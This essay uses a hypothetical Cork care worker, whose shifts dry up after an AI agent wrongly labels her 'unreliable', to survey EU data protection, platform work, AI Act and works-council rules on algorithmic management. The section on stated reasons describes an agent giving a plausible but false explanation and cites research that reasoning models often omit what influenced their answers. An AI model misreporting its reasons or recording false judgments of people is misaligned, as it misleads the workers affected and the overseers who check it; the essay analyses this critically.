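Ruth is a hypothetical home care worker in Cork, Ireland, where EU data protection law applies. Her contract guarantees 15 hours a week, but for two years she has worked about 30 by accepting extra visits that the company's AI agent offers by phone. In the first week of May, the offers stop. Nobody has disciplined her, and the agent still confirms her regular round as politely as before.

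Someone with full access to the company's systems could trace what happened. On 5 May a visit ten minutes from Ruth's home needed cover. For each qualified worker who was free, the software added the travel time in minutes to the number of points by which the worker's reliability score fell short of 100. The agent then rang the five workers with the lowest totals. Ruth's score was 71, so her total was 10 + 29 = 39. The fifth worker's total was 30, so the agent did not ring Ruth. With her April score of 96, her total would have been 14, the lowest.

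Ruth's score fell because the software takes 25 points off anyone whose file contains a note about cancelling. A language model wrote the note in her file, "Unreliable. Cancels at short notice," after two conversations. On 4 April she rang to say that the office had booked her for two clients at eight o'clock, on opposite sides of the city, and she could go to only one. On 22 April she texted that she had a hospital scan in two days and would miss three afternoon visits. The model treated both as cancellations, although the office had caused the first and she had given reasonable notice of the second.

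*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls such a trail decision–action lineage, an auditable chain from source data through inference and decision to action. Without it, even a sympathetic manager could not trace the ranking back to the double booking. If Ruth's company deletes call recordings after 30 days but keeps the notes, by June it will have no recording to check the word "unreliable" against.

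### Finding out that software decided

Ruth will probably get no further than this. When the agent stops ringing a worker, it looks to her like a quiet month. She has never heard of the ranking, so she has no reason to ask about it, and she may assume that clients have gone into hospital or that the coordinator has taken a dislike to her.

Real home care workers are in a similar position. For a 2025 study, Solano-Kamaiko, Tan and Ming interviewed 22 home care workers, agency staff and worker advocates. The workers did not know that agencies already used AI, mainly to match people to shifts, and did not understand how their data could be used or why a system might keep it. Participants feared that employers would blame workers for the AI's mistakes and leave them to prove the AI wrong. They wanted regulation and a say in how agencies use AI. Twenty-two interviews, some of them with agency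 staff and advocates, are too few to show how common this lack of awareness is. It is plausible, though, because office staff use the rostering software and workers see only the result.

Warehouse workers usually know more than home care workers about how they are tracked. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 people who worked in Amazon's US warehouses. All of them knew that a system tracked their work, and many could see their numbers on a screen all day. Some still had to work out the system for themselves. One wondered in his first week how managers knew how many packages he had handled, and searched online rather than ask them. A home care worker has no such screen and often no colleagues nearby to discuss it with.

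Ruth should not have to guess, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell people about automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and to give them meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. The company must do this when it collects the data, without being asked. But Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect someone similarly significantly. Ruth's company could argue that its decisions are not solely automated because a coordinator confirms every booking.

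The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that reply harder to defend in a case about credit scores. A lender refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights, and argued that lenders made the actual decisions. On that view, SCHUFA owed her no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

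The court closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

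A care company that buys its scores from a software supplier is in much the same position as the lender. Whether a coordinator really decides would then depend on how often she departs from the ranking, which only the company's logs can show. Ruth has a stronger argument, because the coordinator sees only the worker who accepts the visit and not the people the agent did not ring, so no person decided to leave Ruth out.

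Ruth must also show that the effect on her is significant. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that one group asked, among other things, how Uber matched drivers with passengers and worked out their average ratings, while the drivers suing Ola asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* reports that the court found that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating their accounts all met this test. A Dutch ruling does not bind an Irish court, but losing half of one's hours is at least as serious as losing some rides.

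### Getting the reasons and the data

Suppose a union representative tells Ruth about the ranking, and she makes a request under Article 15 of the GDPR. She is entitled to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. This is true even if the company successfully argues that the coordinator makes the decisions, because the right to the data, unlike the right to an explanation of the logic, does not depend on Article 22.

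The right covers automated assessments of Ruth as well as facts about her. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and its examples include performance at work and reliability. In Nowak (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The CJEU held that personal data include opinions and assessments of a person, such as an examiner's comments. A note calling Ruth unreliable is therefore her personal data, even though a model wrote it and it is wrong.

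Finding the note may be harder than establishing the right to it. The supplier may hold the agent's memory, in which case a manager who searches the personnel system will miss it. A search for Ruth's name will also miss an entry such as "don't try the Blarney carer for mornings". A company that stores memories as changes to the model, rather than as text, may be unable to produce a readable copy.

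If Article 22 applies, Ruth can also ask how the system reached its result. The leading case began when a phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit too low. The firm that made the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records what an expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive:

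- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value the firm had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm had told her the truth.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles behind an automated decision but need not hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's note on the case. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator can examine the material in private and decide what to release. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judges suggested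 that it may be enough to explain how much different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion suits Ruth well. The company could write, "Your total was 39 and the cut-off was 30. A note about two cancellations took 25 points off your score. Without it you would have come first." Ruth could see from this which part to dispute without doing any mathematics. A reply that the company "considers several factors, including distance and reliability" would be no more useful to her than the one CK got.

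Asking about a decision may itself harm the worker. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020) cites research by Niklas and colleagues on a similar system in Poland, where job centre counsellors became more suspicious of people who asked how the system had calculated a decision. Ruth's agent might also count her question against her. A care company could prevent this by keeping requests and complaints out of any data used for the ranking.

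### Correcting the note

Article 16 of the GDPR gives Ruth the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding her own statement. The claim "cancels at short notice" can be checked against the roster for 4 April, which shows two bookings at eight o'clock, and her dated text about the scan.

The label "unreliable" is harder to challenge, because the company can call it an assessment. The CJEU warned in Nowak that an exam candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong answers, and an employer may likewise argue that Ruth cannot rewrite its opinion of her. Her best reply is that the opinion rests on two events that did not happen as recorded. It also helps her that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, relevant to their purpose and kept no longer than necessary. If these arguments fail, she can add her own statement,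 but that changes nothing if the software subtracts 25 points whenever it finds a note about cancelling.

The hospital scan gives her a separate argument. Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on health data, unless the person has given explicit consent or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. Part of the 25-point deduction came from a medical appointment. The company might answer that its ranking used only the score, which contains no medical information, but accepting that would let any employer get round the ban by having a model summarise the health data first.

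After the company changes the note and recalculates the score, the supplier still has to correct its own copy. Someone must also amend the original record, which lists the 4 April visit as "cancelled by worker". Otherwise the agent may read that entry when it next summarises Ruth's file and write the same note again.

Workers collected their own evidence in another study, *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (Ming, Tolera and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted an open-source phone app that recorded home care workers' locations and asked them to keep a short journal. Eleven workers and 15 advocates in New York State took part, and the main trial lasted between four and eight weeks. For one worker, the hours recorded by the app, the hours recorded by her employer and the hours on her payslip differed by about 30 minutes. Another noticed, while uploading payslips,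 that her employer had not paid her overtime for a holiday.

These records had weaknesses too. The app logged one worker's shifts as later and shorter than they were, possibly because of a poor connection. Few workers uploaded timesheets unless a researcher guided them. Some feared that the journals would count against them. One thought that writing down the extra things she did for clients could get somebody sacked, because agencies discouraged such extras.

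Even workers with good evidence doubted that they could use it alone. One told Ming and colleagues, "I can't defend myself," and said she would need somebody. The researchers recruited mainly through an organisation with ties to a union, and one organiser thought the participants were more committed than most. Workers without such ties are likely to feel even less able to defend themselves.

### Reaching someone who can change the outcome

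The GDPR allows automated decisions in some cases, for instance when they are necessary for a contract. The worker can then insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, though how much this helps her depends on what the human does. Platform workers in the EU have a separate right to review.

Cheon and Erickson describe a review process that can work. Amazon's system records "time off task" when a worker's scanner is idle for more than a few minutes. The manager asks the worker what happened and can clear the record if, for example, the scanner had logged the worker out. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task would mean instant dismissal, so clearing the record could save a worker's job.

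The outcome of a challenge also depends on the manager. One worker explained that managers sometimes believe you and sometimes decide it is your fault and give you a verbal warning. Another, whose record wrongly showed an hour's break, felt lucky to be on good terms with management. Workers also described managers editing the data to improve their own figures. Cheon and Erickson recruited workers through online forums and interviewed no managers, so these accounts give only the workers' side. They still suggest that human discretion can correct errors but also bring back the favouritism that scoring was meant to remove.

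Human review may add little to an automated decision, as Uber's case shows. The company said that members of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each driver after a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator, nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber deactivated their accounts. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, reports that the Amsterdam appeal judges overturned the first court's decision on this point because Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the judges did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold the explanation.

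The Amazon managers heard the worker's side before deciding, but the drivers had no chance to give theirs. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, argues that a reviewer also needs authority. For Ruth, that means a reviewer who can restore her score, not just promise to "look into it".

The reviewer also needs enough time to check the decision. A coordinator who has to review 40 flagged cases in an hour has 90 seconds for each, which is too short to listen to a four-minute call. She will read the agent's summary instead, which contains the mistake she is supposed to find. Polish job centre staff could override their profiling system, but Niklas reported in 2019 that they questioned fewer than one decision in 100. The reasons included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the system was objective.

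A low rate of overrides does not prove that review is a formality, because the software may usually be right. A company could test its reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into their queue. If it added ten invented workers with notes as wrong as Ruth's and the coordinators caught only one, the review would not be working. The 90% of smaller European companies that say people make their decisions would learn more from this test than from another survey.

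Ruth may not be able to reach a person. Fairwork reports that ride-hail and delivery workers in the United States already contest pay discrepancies through a chatbot that replaces most human management. A care company could easily let its agent handle complaints about itself, and the agent might apologise and explain without changing the score. Giving Ruth a named manager's phone number would cost very little and serve her better.

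### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the agent answers Ruth's question by saying, "You weren't offered the visit because a colleague lives closer." This is plausible but false, because the colleague lived 15 minutes away and Ruth lived only 10. When asked for a reason, a language model writes new text that fits the question. It doesn't look up a record of how it made the decision unless the developers have built one and given the model access to it.

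Even a model's step-by-step reasoning does not reliably show what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to exam questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better, but a worker cannot tell from a single explanation whether it leaves out something that affected the decision. In the call-centre experiments, irrelevant facts about an employee reversed some verdicts, and an explanation might not mention such facts.

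A more reliable test is to change the data and run the decision again, which is close to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. Ruth's company ranks workers with a fixed formula, so one calculation is enough. Without the 25-point deduction, she moves from outside the top five to first place. If a language model did the ranking, the company would have to repeat the test many times. If Ruth made the top five in 43 of 50 runs without the note and 4 of 50 with it, the note was the reason she got no call, regardless of what the agent said about distance.

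The company can do this only if it has kept the exact inputs and can still run the same model. Models change, as Luna's did, and a test on a newer one would be weak evidence of why an older one did something. The test also wouldn't show why the model wrote "unreliable". To find out, the company would have to rerun the two conversations with one detail changed, such as a dental check-up instead of a hospital scan, and see whether the model still wrote the note.

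### Getting something back

If Ruth wins, the company deletes the note, her score returns to 96 and the agent starts ringing her again. But other workers have already done the visits she missed in May and June. If she lost 15 hours a week for eight weeks at €15 an hour, she is €1,800 worse off. The GDPR allows people to claim compensation for harm caused by a breach, but she would have to show which visits she would have got. The logs could show every vacancy for which her old score would have put her in the top five, though another worker might have accepted some of those visits first.

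Legal rights can also take years to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK had not received a proper explanation, and the ruling became final. The credit firm gave her no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the firm had done enough. She had to sue again, and the CJEU did not rule until February 2025, more than five years after her first win. A care worker losing €225 a week would probably have found another job long before then.

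The Uber drivers had a stronger means of enforcement. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling on transparency, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). Unlike a right to complain, a daily penalty gives a company a reason to answer quickly. The drivers were also supported by a union and by Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data.

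This kind of support may matter most for workers like Ruth, whose individual losses are too small to interest a lawyer. If a union helped 30 carers at her company request their data, it could compare the replies. It might discover that the agent had marked down everyone who had mentioned a hospital, a pattern none of them could have noticed alone.

### If Ruth worked in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that have applied since February 2026. Previously, companies could not make significant decisions by software alone unless one of three exceptions applied. Now they generally can, provided they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter approach remains mainly for sensitive data, including health data.

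In Cardiff, Ruth could not object merely because software alone had decided whom to ring. She would have to rely on the safeguards, or argue that the decision rested on her hospital scan. The Act helps her in one way, by treating a decision as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. A coordinator who confirms whatever the agent proposes would have trouble showing meaningful involvement. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings would be less useful to Ruth, because British courts may take account of CJEU judgments made since 2021 but do not have to follow them.

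She could still ask for her data, but the company has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search, so a vague request might produce only her contract and payslips. Ruth would do better to ask for the agent's notes about her, every change to her reliability score since March and the ranking for the visit on 5 May.

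## European Union labour rules

Ruth's case in Cork rests on data protection law, which controls how a company uses information about her more than how it arranges her working week. EU labour law has more direct rules on software that manages people, but they protect only those who work through platforms. The AI Act covers ordinary employers too, but its main employment rules do not apply until December 2027. The Quality Jobs Act may one day protect every employee, but the European Commission had not published a proposal by 1 December 2026.

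### Whether a home care company is a platform

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, sets rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Each member state has to write the directive into its own national law. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and that management by app has spread from deliveries to care.

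A company counts as a platform if it meets four conditions:

- it provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, such as a website or an app
- it does so at the request of whoever receives the service
- organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of the service
- it uses automated systems to monitor workers, or to make or support decisions that significantly affect them

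Most home care companies of any size would meet the last three conditions. Clients ask for visits, the company's whole business is sending workers to them, and EVV is automated monitoring. A company that wanted to escape the directive would therefore contest the first condition. It could argue that care takes place in the client's home and not at a distance, but if families book and change visits in an app, the company provides part of its service electronically.

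The directive's preamble contrasts platforms with older ways of organising a service, such as traditional taxi dispatch. A care company whose coordinator takes bookings by phone closely resembles a taxi firm with a dispatcher. If an agent takes the family's message, picks a worker and confirms the visit by text, the company looks more like Uber. Courts have not had time to settle which care companies count as platforms, because the deadline for national laws passed only on 2 December 2026.

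The rules would probably apply differently to the Spanish care platforms that Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo studied. On-demand platforms clearly qualify because they assign jobs by software. Digital agencies choose workers for families, so they qualify if they use automated systems to do it. Marketplaces may not qualify, because the preamble excludes sites that merely display the people available in an area. A marketplace that moves badly rated carers down the page does more than display them, but it may not play the "significant role" in matching that the preamble requires.

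Platform status mainly subjects a company to a presumption of employment and to rules on algorithms. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts must presume that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. This could bring a self-employed carer the minimum wage and sick pay. The rules on algorithms matter more for a home care worker who already has an employment contract, and most of them apply regardless of employment status.

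### Data that platforms may not use

Article 7 of the directive bans automated systems from handling certain kinds of data about workers. Consent makes no difference, which is sensible when refusing could cost a worker her shifts. Each ban would affect something that a care company's agent could easily do:

| Ban | What it could stop in care |
|---|---|
| Data on emotional or psychological state | A retention agent noting that a worker sounded fed up |
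| Data on private conversations | An agent reading a staff group chat |
| Collecting data when someone is neither working nor offering to work | Tracking a worker's phone after her last visit |
| Predicting the use of fundamental rights, such as joining a union | Forecasting who will strike from who is busy on Thursday evenings |
| Inferring health, disability, migration status, ethnicity, religion, politics, union membership or sexuality | Guessing that a worker is pregnant from a sore back and a hospital visit |
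| Identifying someone by searching a biometric database | A voice login that compares the caller with every worker's stored voice |

If a worker texts that she has a hospital scan, the ban on inference does not apply, because the agent has not inferred anything about her health. The GDPR governs what the company may do with the message. If she adds that she is worn out, the stricter ban on emotional data applies, even though she volunteered it. Read literally, this ban is unworkable, because an agent cannot read a text message without processing all of it. Regulators will probably have to focus on what the agent stores and uses afterwards.

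The ban on emotional data also makes some well-meant uses illegal on platforms, such as Maritan's idea of estimating workers' stress so that StaffPro can adjust their workload.

### Explanations, reviews and dismissals

By a worker's first day, a platform must tell her which automated systems it uses, their main criteria and how much each criterion counts. If Ruth's company were a platform under a national law that followed the directive, it would have had to tell her by then that the software takes off 25 points for a note about cancelling. She could also take her ratings to another company, which would help carers who have spent years building good reviews on one marketplace.

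Ruth also would not have to argue about whether the coordinator or the software made the decision, because the directive, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, entitles workers to an explanation even of decisions that an automated system only supports. The company must name a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. If she asks for a review, the company must answer in writing within two weeks.

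The two-week deadline for correcting a wrong decision oddly runs from the date of the decision, not from the complaint. The software passed over Ruth on 5 May, so the company's time would have run out on 19 May, when she still thought she was having a quiet month. If it is too late to correct a decision that infringed her rights, the company must offer adequate compensation. Compensation suits Ruth's case because other workers have already done her visits.

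Under the directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, end her contract or make an equally damaging decision. Clipboard Health's automatic freeze when a nurse's score drops below zero would break this rule in the EU if no person made the decision. Luna's dismissal of the late shop worker would probably satisfy it, because people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override those systems. It forbids punishing these people for doing so, which means a care coordinator could not get a warning for overruling the agent 30 times in a week.

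The right to an explanation and review does not extend to "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, meaning those who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. That could exclude many self-employed carers who sell their services to families through marketplaces and on-demand platforms, unless a court decides that they are employees. A self-employed nurse who takes hospital shifts through an app would keep the right, since a hospital is not a consumer.

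Other articles fit home care well. Platforms must not use monitoring in ways that put undue pressure on employees, which would be a good argument against a score that rewards leaving a fallen client on the floor. They must provide ways to report violence and harassment, so it would not be enough for an agent to turn a complaint about a client's son into a scheduling preference. They must also let workers contact one another privately through the app. Home care workers rarely meet, and private contact might have helped Ruth find others with the same unexplained gap in their income.

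Workers have won some of these points without the directive. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The system served much the same purpose as a reliability score in care. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Data protection authorities can fine platforms that break the directive's rules on algorithms up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

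### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by the deadline, according to a Hungarian summary of EUobserver's reporting (Haász, 2026). About ten more had finished consulting unions and employers or had published a plan. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries that had put it into national law, leaving out Lithuania, and listed eight that had not published a draft law, including Germany and Denmark.

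Until a country passes its law implementing the directive, a worker there generally cannot sue a private company for breaking it. Ireland was not among the four, so Ruth could not use the directive yet even if her company were a platform. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for the delay. It has already fined Ireland €1.5 million for being late with a directive on work-life balance, and Germany €34 million for one on whistle-blowers.

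In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had called for a bill before the deadline and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in that sector. Subcontracting matters in care too, where a platform could hire through a small agency that knows nothing about the algorithm. The directive requires member states to give those workers the same protection as people whom the platform hires itself.

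The delayed national laws could also leave workers with less protection. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The directive forbids governments to use it to justify lowering the protection that platform workers already have, but a union may have to go to court to enforce this.

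### The AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It works largely like a product-safety law. It places most duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops an AI system, and fewer on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. In home care, the provider would normally be a software supplier and the deployer would be the care company.

The AI Act classifies several uses of AI in employment as high-risk: recruiting people, deciding on their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. This applies whether or not the employer is a platform, but only if the software counts as AI. The act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes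 software that only follows rules written by people.

This produces some strange results for the tools that care companies use:

| Tool | Is it AI under the act? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A score showing the share of visits that started on time | No | No |
| A roster program that minimises a cost formula | Unclear | Only if it is AI and allocates visits by behaviour or traits |
| A program that learns from past resignations who will leave | Almost certainly | Probably, since it evaluates workers' behaviour |
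| An LLM agent that texts workers in order of distance | Yes | Probably not |
| An LLM agent that picks workers using notes on their reliability | Yes | Yes |

Aloisi and De Stefano criticise the act for not covering tools like the one in the first row. A nurse can lose her livelihood because of a simple points system that doesn't meet the definition of AI. Such a system is easier to check than a language model, so lighter rules on testing make some sense, but losing a month's shifts is just as serious whichever kind of software causes it.

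A supplier can also argue that its agent is not high-risk because it does only a narrow procedural job, such as texting people whom a coordinator has chosen. That exemption is not available if the system profiles people. Ruth's company uses a fixed formula for its ranking, but the formula relies on notes written by a language model. Because the model is judging her conduct, the company could not easily avoid the rules by calling the formula ordinary arithmetic.

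Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also show that the system meets these requirements before they sell it. For most employment systems, they carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside inspector.

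Employers have fewer duties than suppliers under the EU's AI Act. *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing by Pape for the European Parliament's research service, summarises them as informing workers before using a high-risk system and ensuring human oversight. Employers must also follow the supplier's instructions, choose overseers with suitable training and authority, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a decision based on the system's output seriously harms a worker, she can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The act does not give her a right to have the decision reversed or to recover lost pay.

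These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so suppliers have a reason to sell their agents early. But agents change often. Luna, for example, has run on successive models, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change.

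Since February 2025, the act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A retention agent may therefore not analyse a worker's tone of voice for signs of unhappiness. The ban does not cover inferring unhappiness from a transcript of her words, but the Platform Work Directive would prohibit this if the company were a platform. Since August 2026, the act has also required developers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Luna's practice of not telling some job applicants that they are talking to an AI would be hard to defend in the EU.

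### Who answers for bought software

Suppose Ruth's company bought its agent from a supplier. The supplier's model wrote the false note, the company chose the deduction, and each could blame the other. Under the AI Act, the supplier would be responsible for a badly designed system and the company for using it carelessly, but neither would owe Ruth her lost pay under the act itself. The Platform Work Directive is simpler for workers because the platform must correct or compensate for the decision, whoever wrote the software. The platform can then try to recover the money from its supplier.

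Aloisi and De Stefano want a similar rule for all employers, with suppliers also accountable for flawed systems. Employers and suppliers both need to be accountable, because a home care company with six office staff cannot test a language model for bias, and a worker should not have to find out which of three software companies produced a note about her.

A care company that sets up a general-purpose AI system to choose workers based on their past conduct may turn it into a high-risk system. The company then takes on the duties of a provider, including documentation and assessment. A manager who connects an office chatbot to personnel files is unlikely to know this.

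### The Quality Jobs Act

Before proposing a law on working conditions, the Commission must consult unions and employers' organisations twice. It began the first consultation on the Quality Jobs Act after publishing a roadmap in December 2025, and opened the second in July 2026. According to Pape, the Commission considered action in five areas: AI and algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the green and digital transitions, and enforcement.

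In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament called for a law that would extend much of the Platform Work Directive to every worker and employer in the EU. Members reasoned that platforms pioneered algorithmic management but ordinary companies now use it widely. The resolution also cites a survey in which fewer than half of employed people said their employer had informed them about the digital technologies it used, while more than half of employers and managers said they had done so.

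Parliament's version would cover Ruth whether or not her company is a platform. Employers would have to tell workers about the systems they use and explain decisions on task allocation, scheduling, evaluation, pay and discipline, and workers could ask for a review. A human would have to make every decision to hire or dismiss someone, renew a contract, change pay or impose discipline. The agent could still reduce the number of extra visits Ruth gets by itself, because that decision is not on the list. Parliament also asked for explanations in "reasonable time", which is weaker than the directive's two-week deadline for answering a request for review.

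The resolution calls for a ban on collecting, storing or otherwise processing the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health data, and inferences about them. This ban is probably too broad. Taken literally, it would stop a care company from recording that a pregnant worker must not lift clients until October. A workable law would need an exception for adjustments that protect the worker.

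Parliament cannot propose the law itself, and the Commission does not have to follow the resolution. Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November 2026 that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped for adoption in early December. The next day, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters in Brussels ahead of the proposal's publication, according to the EFBWW, a European federation of construction workers' unions. Even a strong proposal would take years to help workers. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law. At that pace, a Quality Jobs Act proposed in December 2026 would reach national law in late 2031.

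### What unions, employers and lawyers want

BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that too much regulation could damage competitiveness and undermine negotiations between employers and unions. Pape reports that BusinessEurope considers job quality in Europe good by world standards and thinks the bigger problems are an ageing workforce and a shortage of people with the right skills. Care companies also face that shortage, and might add that small companies already have many rules to follow under the GDPR, the AI Act and health and safety law. Parliament shares some of this concern and asked for rules in proportion to an employer's size and resources.

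The European Trade Union Confederation wants a law on algorithmic management that keeps humans in control, as well as limits on subcontracting, a right to disconnect and action on stress. EU law currently covers psychosocial risks, such as stress from overwork, only implicitly, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026). The Commission's options for addressing these risks range from guidance to legislation. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that the head of the Finnish unions' joint Brussels office fears the political climate will weaken the new rules. The unions at the Brussels rally had other priorities, chiefly subcontracting and labour agencies.

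Aloisi and De Stefano argue that privacy law was never meant to protect people's working conditions. A roster could use accurate data, serve a lawful purpose and be clearly explained, and still allow ten minutes for a twenty-minute drive. They want employers to assess a system's risks before and during its use, and to suspend it if it does harm. They also want independent human review of decisions and a ban on monitoring union activity.

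The strongest reason for new legislation is that existing law may help Ruth correct a false note but does little for a worker whose score is accurate and whose targets are impossible. Health and safety law requires employers to prevent harm from work, but it has no specific rules for this software. BusinessEurope's concern about overlapping laws is fair, but it is a better reason to merge the paperwork than to leave employees without rights that platform workers are due to get. Whatever the law requires, workers will also need some influence over how their employer sets up the software.

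### Works councils and the German experiment

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in dealings with their employer. Its powers vary between countries. Under ordinary consultation, the employer has to explain its plans and listen to the council's views, but can then go ahead. Germany also has co-determination, under which the employer cannot act on certain subjects without the council's agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with members from both sides and a neutral chair decides.

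Co-determination covers technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the start and end of daily working hours. A care company with a works council would therefore need the council's agreement before introducing visit tracking, reliability scores or an agent that stores notes on staff. The council could agree on condition that, for example, a lateness score excludes visits that follow an emergency, or that the company deletes notes after three months. These terms would bind the employer and protect workers who would never complain on their own.

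A 2021 German law strengthened works councils' position on AI, for instance by making it easier for them to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. According to the OECD, workers' representatives welcome the law but consider it insufficient, partly because it helps only where a council exists. Staff can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, but most small companies have none. The law on works councils also exempts church charities, including Caritas and Diakonie, which are among Germany's largest care employers. Their staff elect separate committees under church rules.

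Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed German managers and works council members in 2024 and 2025. Both groups reported growing acceptance of AI, so works councils do not seem to be simply blocking it. The researchers suggest that people's own experience with AI tools may explain this. Only a minority of companies were turning productivity gains into job cuts, which may also have helped.

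In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez tested for the OECD whether consultation can improve the software, using a simulated algorithmic management system in three German manufacturing firms. Changing the system's settings affected both the firm's productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the options and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

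Aloisi and De Stefano cite this as evidence that participation improves innovation, which slightly overstates the result. The participants assessed the gains themselves in a simulation, and no firm used the agreed design and measured its effect on output. Milanez calls for tests with more people, sectors and countries. German manufacturing is also about as favourable a setting as possible, given its long tradition of works councils. The result is still evidence against the assumption that every protection for workers reduces a company's productivity.

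Outside Germany, many home care workers would have at most the EU's general right to consultation. The directive that grants this right lets countries exempt either companies with fewer than 50 employees or workplaces with fewer than 20. Parliament's resolution would use the same directive for consultation on algorithms, so a care company with 15 staff might have to tell them about its new agent but not consult them.

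Aloisi and De Stefano think even consultation is too weak if it comes shortly before installation, and want unions to bargain over whether and how a company introduces such systems. Care workers may find bargaining harder than factory workers, because a strike can leave clients in bed and hurts them first. This difficulty would make a right to agree on the settings in advance more valuable to care workers.

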